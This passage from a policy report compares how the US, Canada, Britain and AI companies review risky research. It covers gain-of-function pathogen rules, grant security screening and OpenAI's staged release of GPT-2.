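By July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects for the department's review. Researchers made three of them acceptable by changing them or removing parts, and the department did not fund the fourth. In two cases the reviewers recommended changes but found no feasible, less risky way to answer the same question.

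The small number of referrals, four in more than seven years, could mean that such research is rare, that NIH staff read "reasonably anticipated" narrowly, or that researchers avoided the review. A committee at NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, told applicants whose work might need department-level review that they could go ahead with it, modify or drop the relevant part, or submit a new proposal. Some presumably dropped that part. This might have been the test's most useful effect, but the count of referrals would not include it.

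Another HHS agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, develops medical defences against epidemics and attacks. It coordinated the department-level reviews, but its own policy was to reject any outside proposal its panel judged to involve gain-of-function research (GAO). The same project could therefore be ineligible there but open to negotiation at another HHS agency.

Experts also disagreed about the benefits. When GAO asked eight experts about gain-of-function research of concern, seven said it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. One believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that such research had caused the COVID-19 pandemic, while the other seven identified no outbreak that had definitely come from it. Reviewers who disagree this much about past research will probably also weigh the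 risks and benefits of a new proposal differently.

### The 2025 order and the paused projects

In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy to replace both the list and the 2017 test. It would have covered more experiments than before, though fewer than a 2023 proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for tighter controls since the bird-flu papers, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways" than the old guidance.

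The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House science office to revise or replace the policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) reproduces the order's definition. It covers research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease, if the research "could result in significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes:

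- making the agent's effects more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the protection from a vaccine
- conferring resistance to useful drugs or other interventions, or helping the agent to evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

These are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. The main change was the removal of the list of 15 agents, so outcomes that had once helped reviewers sort a few hundred projects a year now applied to research on every infectious disease. Only the clause about societal consequences still distinguished pandemic flu from minor infections such as cold sores.

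NIH published its notice on 18 June 2025 and gave grant holders until 30 June to look for matching projects it had not already identified. It accepted no requests for exceptions. Meanwhile, its own staff were reviewing the grants. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces NIH's account from the social network X. According to that account, the director's office had asked NIAID for projects that could fall under the definition. NIAID staff drew up a list, then shortened it after they "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects really were dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

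NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), an activist and research organisation that works on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House that *Science* obtained. Treatment Action Group could not tell how many of those concerned tuberculosis.

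NIH's defence was that the pause was only a first step, and that NIAID staff should not pre-empt the final decision on each project, which would come later under a policy the White House had yet to write. This argument has some merit, because a first screener who quietly removes doubtful cases defeats the purpose of a second, more careful screen, particularly if that screener works for the institute that funded the projects.

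Scientists replied that many projects on the list posed no such danger. According to Treatment Action Group, NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 tuberculosis awards under the outcome about drug resistance and detection. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and in some, researchers were trying to weaken the bacterium. The group cites The Washington Post's report that Memoli had added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. ASM, the American microbiologists' society, led a letter protesting that the suspended research was already subject to close scrutiny. These organisations represent people who wanted the grants restored, but their description of the projects is specific, and NIH's public statement did not dispute it.

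NIH's account is also hard to reconcile with its own notice, which ordered the suspension of projects "meeting the definition", not projects that might conceivably meet it. Deciding whether a project meets the definition requires assessing whether it could have significant societal consequences, yet NIH faulted its staff for making such an assessment. For example, tuberculosis killed about 1.3 million people in the year before the suspensions, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so an expert could reasonably doubt that a laboratory strain would cause a new catastrophe.

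The harm from false positives depended on how long the pause lasted. A pause of a few weeks might have done little harm while making sure that no dangerous project was missed. But the projects were still on hold in July 2026, a year later (NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). By then, the pause was probably no different from a refusal for a doctoral student or laboratory technician on one of those grants.

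### The July 2026 policy

The replacement, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), finally came out on 28 July 2026, dated 20 July. The government describes it as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". The policy keeps the seven outcomes, with a few changes. The outcome on susceptibility now covers harm to animals and plants, and a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life.

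| | Organisms covered | What the research does | What reviewers have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 list | 15 named agents and toxins | Any of seven effects | Whether someone could misapply the results to pose a significant threat |
| 2017 test | Any likely pandemic pathogen | Creates, transfers or uses an enhanced version | What is "likely" and "reasonably anticipated" |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease | Seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes | Whether it could have significant societal consequences |
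| 2026 policy | Almost any harmful microbe or biological toxin | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes | What risk is "substantial", and whether it could have significant negative societal consequences |

The policy creates two categories of research that could have significant negative consequences for society. Dangerous gain-of-function research "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes, and federal agencies may not fund it. Potential dangerous gain-of-function research only "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes. Agencies may fund it after an independent body has checked that it doesn't belong in the prohibited category.

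So a project's eligibility for federal funding can depend on whether its risk is substantial or only potential. Under the policy, a project has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial". GAO had criticized an undefined probability in the 2017 test, and the new policy has a similar gap, but now a project whose risk is judged substantial loses any chance of federal money.

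Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist on any life-sciences project must decide whether it fits either category and sign a written statement of the answer, called an attestation. If the project may fit, the scientist works with a local committee of at least five experts, called an institutional review entity, on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. The university's designated contact certifies that applications are accurate. If the funder is interested, the scientist and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiments out of the prohibited category.

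These documents go to a single, government-wide independent third-party review body. Its members will include government officials and specialists in fields such as microbiology, biosafety, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. It should make a recommendation within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 in emergencies and cases critical to national security. The funding agency then makes its decision. The review body isn't fully a third party, because the funding agencies set it up, but it is further from any one agency's grant programme than NIAID's committee was. The body has to supply its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must also report publicly each year on its recommendations, but the policy doesn't guarantee that the public will see the names, so GAO's complaint about the old review group may apply to this one too.

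A single body should at least make the later decisions more consistent, since the same people will see proposals from every agency. White House officials may compare a sample of studies from different agencies to check whether the agencies apply the policy the same way. None of the earlier US systems seems to have included such a check, and it could produce the first real figures on consistency in this field. However, thousands of individual scientists will make the first decision, and the body will normally see a project only if one of them, or someone at the university or funding agency, flags it.

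The review body could have too many cases from the start. If NIH sent it all the projects paused in 2025 and the 172 others that Memoli flagged, it would have about 210 cases. That is more than fifty times the number NIH referred for department-level review between 2017 and mid-2025. Some of those grants will have ended and others may be easy to clear, but the policy sets no consequence for missing its 90-day target.

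### Audits and penalties

The main defence against scientists who wrongly answer no is an audit. The review body may randomly check up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but it could check none and still comply. Even at the full 25%, a perfect auditor would catch on average a quarter of the wrong answers. In the worked example above, it would take a great deal of expert time to re-examine about 2,370 approved projects, for a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two missed hazards. Funding agencies also have to review the attestations on proposals they are considering.

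An audit can work mainly by deterring violations, as tax audits do, and the penalties here are large. An institution or scientist that breaks the policy can lose current grants immediately and become ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, wording taken from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for triple damages.

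A scientist whose project unexpectedly produces a prohibited outcome must stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failing to recognise the outcome can bring the same five-year exclusion as lying. A scientist who flags a harmless project loses some months, so a cautious one will flag anything doubtful or, more likely, propose something else. The audits examine only negative answers, and nothing in the policy could detect a useful study that someone decided not to propose.

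### An AI-designed virus under the policy

Suppose a federally funded university team uses an AI model to design a virus that infects bacteria, hoping to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The team wants the virus to attack more strains of bacteria than its natural relatives do.

The policy generally does not prohibit work done only on a computer. This exemption covers building models and software and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents". It does not apply if the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as of concern.

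Once the team proposes to make the virus, the policy applies. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microbe that can harm a human, animal, plant "or other living organism", and bacteria are living organisms. Changing the range of hosts is one of the seven outcomes. Read literally, this medical project meets every criterion for prohibited research except the last, that it could have significant negative consequences for society. The team would presumably answer no to that and attest that the project is neither dangerous nor potentially dangerous. If the virus infected mammals instead of bacteria, the same outcome would apply, but the honest answer about consequences might well be different, in which case the proposal would go to the review body or be ineligible. Both projects fall under the same listed outcome, so only the judgment about consequences distinguishes them.

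Reviewers would also find it hard to assess a virus designed from scratch. Most of the outcomes are comparisons ("enhancing", "increasing", "altering"), and, as with NIH's risk groups, such a virus may have no obvious parent to compare it with. There will be no laboratory data on it either. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works as predicted, or how risky it is. The review body therefore has to decide whether to allow this work before it has the evidence the work would supply.

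If the project goes ahead, its DNA order gets another check. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy that requires anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify the customer and the sequence. This usefully covers the step between a design file and a physical organism. But federal standards officials have warned that current screening tools could miss new sequences designed by AI, and Microsoft found a similar problem with altered toxins. The policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, not on the developers of the design software.

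There are good reasons to exempt the computer work. Many designs will never function, the same tools help to develop drugs, and a funding ban would not reach a private company's model. But a team can publish a dangerous design or release the model that produced it, and someone with no federal funding can then try to build the organism. Privately funded institutions that receive no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy. The government's definition of significant negative consequences includes "an information hazard", yet the policy exempts purely computational projects, for which this is the main hazard.

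Officials have known about this problem since at least 2022, when the biosecurity board was discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster (Zimmer and Mueller). The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee some computer-only projects. Under the 2026 policy, the White House science office will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI meets biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the result as an attempt to draw a clear line between high-risk research and studies solely about technology. The line is fairly clear, unlike most of the policy. Whether it is in the right place depends on how much of the danger comes from having a design and how much from having the skill to make it, and AI may be changing that balance.

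### Too loose and too strict

Lipsitch was less impressed than he had been in 2024. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes his view that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's wording allows both. An official who wanted to stop a study of ordinary flu could cite the outcome on hosts and say that any new flu strain could have serious consequences, while another could approve nearly the same study by finding the risk less than substantial. Under the policy, reviewers also weigh the possible benefit for vaccines and treatments against the harm to society, so the definition of research the government calls unacceptable "in any circumstance" depends partly on case-by-case judgment.

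Other critics expect the strict reading to prevail. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the purpose is to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. In *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, the centre Osterholm directs, Allen Segal of ASM argues for investing in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. The suspensions give these critics some support, because NIH's leaders read very similar wording strictly in 2025. The projects they halted included antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

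The government responds that some research is too dangerous to fund and that researchers should be accountable for recognising when their work is that dangerous. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, made both arguments in The Wall Street Journal on the day of the policy's release. The policy also states that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Even its supporters need to know how officials will interpret its key terms, but the policy leaves that to guidance from each funding agency.

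The review body was due by 18 October 2026. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November, and another gives them 180, until 16 January 2027. NIH told its grant holders to expect the guidance within 120 days. On 16 November the Congressional Research Service still described implementation as ongoing, and NIH does not seem to have issued its guidance by early December. NIH has promised to process the paused projects once both the guidance and the review body exist.

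## Canada's research-security checks: individual assessment and published lists

Research security means protecting research from theft, foreign interference and transfer to military or hostile users. It is more about who could get the results, while American reviewers of pathogen research mostly ask what an experiment could produce. The Canadian government counts AI among the fields that worry it most.

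Canada screens federal research grants for security risks in two ways. Officials assess projects one at a time under the 2021 National Security Guidelines for Research Partnerships. Two published lists determine which projects are ineligible under the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, in force since May 2024. Some grants go through both checks, so Canada offers the closest thing to a direct comparison of case-by-case review and written criteria. The comparison is imperfect because the Guidelines focus on the companies researchers work with, while the lists focus on the researchers' own ties.

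### Individual assessment

The Guidelines apply to selected federal grants with a private-sector partner. The government tried them first on Alliance grants, which the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC) awards for research with outside organisations, and has since extended them to other funders. The Government of Canada's *Risk Assessment Review Process* sets out the steps of the review.

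1. The researchers fill in a form about the nature of the research and about the partner, including its affiliations, any government control over it and any criminal history. They also propose ways to reduce the risks they find.
2. The funding agency checks the form against public sources. If it sees a possible risk, an internal committee discusses the application and decides whether to consult the security agencies. Scientific reviewers judge the project's merit separately and never see the form.
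3. The agency refers doubtful applications to Public Safety Canada, the department responsible for national security, usually after they have passed the scientific review. The department leads the assessment itself or gives it to one of two intelligence agencies.
4. Public Safety may also consult other departments, for example about the project's economic benefits, before it sends its advice to the funding agency.
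5. The funding agency decides. It can fund the project as proposed, require more safeguards or refuse. A refused applicant gets a letter and can ask for a meeting.

The form's questions are the same for everyone, but no score or threshold determines the answer. NSERC also relies on trust after the award. According to its *Research security* page, it expects grant holders to confirm in their regular reports that the safeguards are in place.

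### Two lists and a signature

The list policy was much vaguer at first. In February 2023 ministers told the funding agencies to refuse grants for sensitive research if anyone on the project was affiliated with an institution connected to the military or security services of a risky foreign state. The Logic's *Feds won't name countries targeted in research-security crackdown* reported that the government would not list the countries and did not yet know what all the sensitive areas were. Researchers had to guess until January 2024, when the government published its lists. It applied them to funding competitions that opened from 1 May.

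One list covers 11 broad fields of sensitive technology research, each with sub-categories, and only work in a sub-category counts. The AI sub-categories include machine learning and computer vision, according to the University of Windsor. The other list names universities, institutes and laboratories with military or state-security connections. They are in China, Iran and Russia, according to OpenSanctions' *[CA-NRO] Named Research Organizations JSON*, an entry in a database of sanctions and similar lists.

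A grant is ineligible only if the project aims to advance a technology on one list and someone working on it currently has a position at an organisation on the other, does research there, or receives its money or other support. When a project aims to advance a listed technology, each researcher with a named role on the grant signs an attestation that they have no such tie. Students and staff without a named role can't have these ties either, but they don't sign.

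Anyone can check whether an institution is on a published list, but deciding whether a project "advances" a technology takes judgment. The Government of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of a social scientist who uses AI to sort data. The policy doesn't cover that project unless the researcher also improves the AI, in which case they must report it. The government advises researchers who are unsure to lean towards caution.

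Twice a year, officials check small random samples of funded grants for undeclared sensitive technologies and false attestations. According to *New Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* (2023), from Canada's industry department (ISED), Public Safety receives the signed forms, the grant's title and its public abstract for the attestation checks. A researcher who breaks the rules may have to repay the grant and could permanently lose access to federal funding.

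### One AI grant under both systems

Suppose a professor applies for an Alliance grant to help drones recognise objects more reliably, with a Canadian drone maker as partner. A co-investigator also holds a part-time post at a university abroad. The list policy applies because the research would advance computer vision, and the Guidelines apply because a company is involved, but the result of each check depends on the details.

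| The co-investigator's situation | Published lists | Individual assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The foreign university is a named organisation | Ineligible, unless the co-investigator gives up the post or leaves the project | Officials could refuse, require safeguards or accept the risk |
| The university has close military ties but is not on the list | Eligible | Officials could still refuse or require safeguards |
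| The university is on the list, but the co-investigator resigned last month | Eligible | Officials could still ask about the old tie |
| The university is on the list, but the team only uses existing AI software | Outside the policy | Officials could still refuse or require safeguards |
| The university is on the list, and no company is involved | Ineligible, as in the first case | No assessment |

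Officials who assess each grant individually can respond to a university's military ties even if the university isn't listed. But the professor can't predict their decision, and may learn it only after writing the proposal and passing scientific review. The professor can check the lists in a few minutes. A grant that falls under both systems has to pass both, so a careful plan for protecting the data can't make up for a listed affiliation.

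The resignation looks like a loophole, because someone who resigned last month may still have close friends and unfinished work at the university. The government ignores past ties to be fair to researchers and to let them comply by ending a relationship. Eligibility also applies to one grant at a time, so the professor could keep working with someone from a listed university on a separate project, as long as that person had no part in the drone research.

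### Referrals, refusals and delays

Two official reports give figures for the Guidelines. ISED's *Progress Report on the Implementation of Canada's National Security Guidelines* (2023) covers the first year, when only Alliance grants were included. The Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* covers April 2023 to March 2024 and adds a biomedical programme.

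| | July 2021 to July 2022 | April 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,158 | 1,140 |
| Referred to Public Safety | 48 (4%) | 24 (2%) |
| Refused on security grounds | 32 | 4 |
| Funded as proposed after referral | 13 | 7 |
| Funded with extra safeguards | 1 | 9 |
| Withdrawn after referral | 2 | 4 |

The later report also lists 1,739 applications and the same 32 refusals for the 20 months to March 2023. This suggests that all the refusals came from the first year's applications. However, the figures in the two reports don't seem to have been counted the same way, since the 20-month total includes fewer administrative rejections than the first 12 months alone.

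Officials refused two-thirds of the referred applications in the first year and one in six in 2023–24. The government thinks researchers are getting better at assessing risk. By its count, 65% of applicants accurately identified their project's risks in 2023–24, up from 47% in the earlier period. The refusal rate may also have fallen because officials had started attaching conditions to projects more often, and because 10 of the 24 referrals came from the biomedical programme, which had no security refusals. Some researchers may also have stopped proposing risky partnerships, which the figures would not show.

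In the first year, the agency's own check added one or two business days on average, while referred applications faced what ISED called "exceptional delays". In 2023–24, NSERC met its target times for about 74% of the Alliance decisions that needed no referral, but only 14% of those that did. It planned to extend its targets by the 10 weeks that a security review requires, which would make the targets more realistic but would not speed up the reviews.

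The biomedical programme met all its deadlines by sending applications for security review before the scientific review had finished. But this meant the security agencies spent time on four projects that failed on scientific merit. A funder with many more referrals would have to choose between delaying good projects and using scarce security staff on weak ones.

The volume of reviews is small for now. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of the Funding to Build Canada's Research Security Capacity* reports that there were enough staff for the reviews, but some people worried that there would not be once the Guidelines covered more grants. Universities also do much of the work. In 2022–23 the government gave 48 of them about C$24.7 million for research security, which helped pay for 42 full-time-equivalent positions.

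### Missing results for the lists

The government promised to publish the list policy's first-year results, including the outcome of the random checks, in late 2025. In July 2026 the latest report on ISED's annual reports page was still the one for 2023–24, so there is no official count of refusals under the lists or of attestations that turned out to be wrong.

The lists probably cost the government less per application than a security assessment does, partly because universities do much of the checking. For example, compliance staff at the University of Calgary reviewed 622 applications in the policy's first year, according to the university's *2024-25 Research Security Performance Objectives Report*.

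Even when the results come out, a low count of false attestations may not show that they are rare. The government calls its samples small but doesn't give their size. If one attestation in 100 were false, a random sample of 50 would contain no false ones about 60% of the time, so even a perfect check would find none. A checker working from a title and an abstract could also miss a tie that the researcher had hidden.

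None of the published figures for the Guidelines is an error rate. The first year's two-thirds refusal rate doesn't prove that the funding agency referred the right projects, because "unmitigable" was the security agencies' own judgment and nobody knows which of the 36 refused projects would have caused harm. The reports also don't track whether any approved projects leaked, and a leak might stay secret for years anyway.

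In Research Money's *Canada's approach to protecting sensitive research lacks integration and scientific evidence*, Martha Crago, a former vice-president of research at McGill University and a member of an expert panel on the subject, says "We have no evidence base" for what works. She wants the government to fund studies of this. A speaker at an American workshop on the same problem suggested counting the researchers who ask for help or complete their forms accurately, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025). These numbers can be collected, but they measure cooperation with the system more than harm prevented.

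### Secrecy, profiling and chilled collaboration

An applicant refused under the Guidelines may never learn the exact reason. The published process includes a letter and a meeting, with no mention of an appeal. The usual reasons for refusal are public. In the first year, the partners in refused projects had public ties to foreign states known to target universities and companies, a public record of breaking import or export rules, or both. Applicants often left this information off their forms. Knowing the common reasons gives researchers some reassurance about the typical case, but it isn't enough to contest a particular refusal.

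Discretion also leaves room for ethnic profiling, because officials judge foreign connections and some researchers have more of them than others. Officials preparing the 2024 restrictions worried about creating a chill in ethnic communities, according to internal documents described in *Ottawa worried about chill in ethnic communities over research security*, on the website of FIPA, a freedom-of-information group.

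NSERC's *Tri-agency guidance on research security* includes the funding agencies' principle that security measures "must never lead to discrimination against or profiling of" researchers. When ISED (2023) revised the risk form, it stopped accepting safeguards based on people's citizenship or country of residence, so a professor can't, for example, make a project look safer by promising to keep Chinese students off it.

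The government's statistical defence is weaker. Among Alliance applicants who identified as a visible minority, the success rate rose from 80% in the two years before the Guidelines to 85% in the first year after. For applicants who did not, it rose from 82% to 86%. These rates exclude rejected applications, apparently including 86 rejected for incomplete risk forms. They also combine researchers of Chinese and Iranian origin with every other minority, and omit anyone who decided not to apply. Even if all four security refusals in 2023–24 had involved one ethnic group, the overall success rate for minorities would hardly have changed. The figures are good evidence that the Guidelines did not shut minority researchers out of the programme, but they can't rule out bias in the few cases that reached the security agencies.

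Canada's published lists don't seem to have reduced the fear of collaborating much, although a clear list should help because researchers can see what it covers. The University of Regina's *Research Security Weekly Update*, summarising a 2025 conference, describes researchers, particularly those early in their careers, who avoid international collaborations or student hires because they misunderstand the two policies. The University of British Columbia's *2025 Research Security Conference Final Report* also mentions effects on recruiting and keeping international students, particularly since 2024. Neither gives a number, so it is hard to say how common these problems are. The government's advice to lean towards caution may contribute, because a young professor without a permanent job has much more to lose by joining the wrong collaboration than by passing one up.

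### What the lists miss and whom they exclude

Technology lists go out of date, and AI changes quickly. In February 2025 the government released a separate *Sensitive Technology List*, which officials can use for foreign investment reviews and export controls. It has an entry for generative AI, according to the University of Waterloo's *Sensitive Technology List (STL)* page, but the research list does not seem to have one. This may make little difference, because the research list's "machine learning" entry should cover most generative AI, though an entry that broad also covers a great deal of harmless AI research.

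The list of institutions has the same problem by design. A grant remains subject to the lists that were public when the researcher applied, so adding an institution doesn't affect existing grants. This gives researchers certainty, but the government accepts that some ties it now considers dangerous will continue until the grants end.

A hostile organisation can also stay off the list by hiding what it is. In September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said that more than 100 UK-linked academics had worked on projects that Chinese intelligence secretly funded through the China General Technology Research Institute. The Associated Press's *UK tells academics to cut ties with Chinese institute* (2026) reports that some of the work was on AI. A Canadian researcher in that position could sign an attestation while unknowingly working for a foreign intelligence service.

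ISED acknowledges that unlisted institutions may be risky and encourages researchers to check their partners even when they are not on a list. The Guidelines provide a second check, but only for covered grants with a private-sector partner. For other grants, screening of unlisted institutions would mostly depend on the university's own caution.

The lists can also exclude too much. A graduate student with a small stipend from a named university is as ineligible as the head of one of its weapons laboratories, and officials can't accept safeguards or consider how useful the research is in either case. The government answers that the ban is narrow, since it covers only current ties and projects that advance a listed technology, and that anyone can regain eligibility by ending the tie. That is a reasonable answer for a professor with an honorary title abroad, but less so for a student who needs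 the stipend to pay rent.

### Graded ties in the United States and advice in Britain

The US Defense Department tries to combine written criteria with a graded response, using a decision matrix for reviewing researchers' foreign ties that it released in June 2023. NC State University's *Research Security* page lists four factors: taking part in foreign talent-recruitment programmes, funding from countries of concern, patents filed outside the US, and links to organisations on US restricted lists. The matrix can separate a serious tie from a minor one, which Canada's lists can't do. It is also broader in some ways, since the department counts co-authorship with a listed person as a risk factor, whereas in Canada co-authoring a paper with someone from a named organisation doesn't by itself create an affiliation.

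American agencies remain inconsistent with each other despite having written factors. The University of Rochester's *Federal Agency Risk Reviews of Fundamental Research Projects* compares what several of them consider. The Army Research Lab looks at collaboration with any institution or person from a "strategic competitor", while the National Science Foundation considers undisclosed appointments and the research's foreseeable national-security uses. A scientist who openly works with a Chinese university could therefore worry one agency more than another. Life scientists are also subject to the 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens, which bans federal funding for work with foreign "entities of concern".

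Britain's Research Collaboration Advice Team advises universities on the security risks of international research, but the universities decide what to do. The team was one of the models for Canada's Research Security Centre, whose regional advisers answer researchers' questions and run training. Public Safety Canada found that small and medium-sized universities relied on these advisers more than large ones did, because large ones could afford their own security offices.

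An adviser can consider the details of a project but can't block it, so a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken refusal. However, a university that wants the money can ignore a correct warning. The British government went further over the China General Technology Research Institute when its security minister told academics to "end all arrangements" with it (Associated Press). This instruction was more like a list with one name on it than advice about a particular project. Academics who didn't know who was really paying them would have had little reason to ask for advice.

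## Publication review inside AI companies

Publication review is an organisation's internal check on whether, when and in what form its researchers may publish. A company has more control over its researchers than a grant funder does, because it pays for the work and owns the results. A scientist who is refused a grant can look for other money and can still publish finished work. Reviewers at an AI company often judge findings that could help a competitor or damage a product's reputation, so capture is an even more obvious worry than it is on a university committee.

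People worried about misuse had asked for this kind of review. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report with Miles Brundage as lead author, suggested learning from biosecurity and computer security, where researchers don't always publish everything at once. Brundage and his co-authors suggested assessing risks before publication, sharing some results only with trusted organisations, and letting outsiders use a powerful system through a central service without getting a copy. They offered these as ideas to explore, not as a finished policy. A year later, three of them (Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) helped write OpenAI's announcement of the first famous attempt at such a review.

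### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model was weak by current standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable. But it wrote long passages better than any earlier model, and OpenAI decided not to release the full model, the training code or the dataset. The company published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

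OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as misleading news articles, fake social media posts and phishing emails. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce its results, but hoped that holding the model back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. It said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

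| 2019 | Largest public model | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model could be misused, and the field needed time to discuss it |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first model but much less so than the full one, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners were studying the risks, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
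| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and readers found the text only slightly more credible than the previous model's |

OpenAI published no criteria for the February decision. In May it listed some of the factors it was weighing, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others would replicate the model, any evidence of misuse, and the demand for beneficial uses. It gave no weights or thresholds for these factors, so outsiders could not have used them to predict when it would release the next model.

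OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, though a person had helped choose the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could then produce propaganda for them. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but it had estimated in August that a useful detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Detectors need such high accuracy because, as in the worked example above, false alarms add up quickly when most of the text is genuine.

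OpenAI found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had used it that way. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. These findings are weak evidence about whether withholding the full model was necessary. Perhaps spammers never wanted GPT-2, or perhaps they would have used the full model if OpenAI had released it in February. Staged release produces no evidence about the model still withheld, which is supposed to be the dangerous one.

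OpenAI's use of the credibility scores is also questionable. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning has some merit because the previous model was already public, but a developer who compares each model only with the last one could justify releasing almost anything in small enough steps, which is the "slow drip" problem inside a single company.

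By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Critics of the staged release

EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected mainly to how OpenAI had made the decision. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks instead of a proper risk assessment. It had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing it to academics who might have tested the claims, and had set no date or plan for a full release. EFF was not convinced that a single research organisation could objectively evaluate the effects of its own work, and wanted it to consult a broader group of experts before deciding.

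EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of its decision as "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means telling a software maker about a flaw and keeping it secret until the maker has fixed it, much as Microsoft's team did with the DNA-screening companies. But no patch could fix society's vulnerability to fake text, so it was unclear what OpenAI was waiting for.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online AI magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that secrecy suits some dangerous technologies better than others. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with an altered photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Zhang therefore thought publicity was the best defence against fake text, and he suggested that OpenAI commit to a release date if it still wanted a delay. A reply in the same magazine,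 *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, questioned the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

Others doubted that withholding the model would stop anyone. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching group fast.ai, estimated that someone could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype.

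Replication was quick, as the critics had predicted, but in August OpenAI reported that nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size. The AI company Hugging Face had decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had at first withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar system they had built. OpenAI's example therefore seems to have delayed public access by some months, though nobody knows whether the delay prevented any harm.

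The accusation of hype is harder to settle. OpenAI got a great deal of publicity, but it also gave the full model away within nine months, which a company protecting a valuable product would not do.

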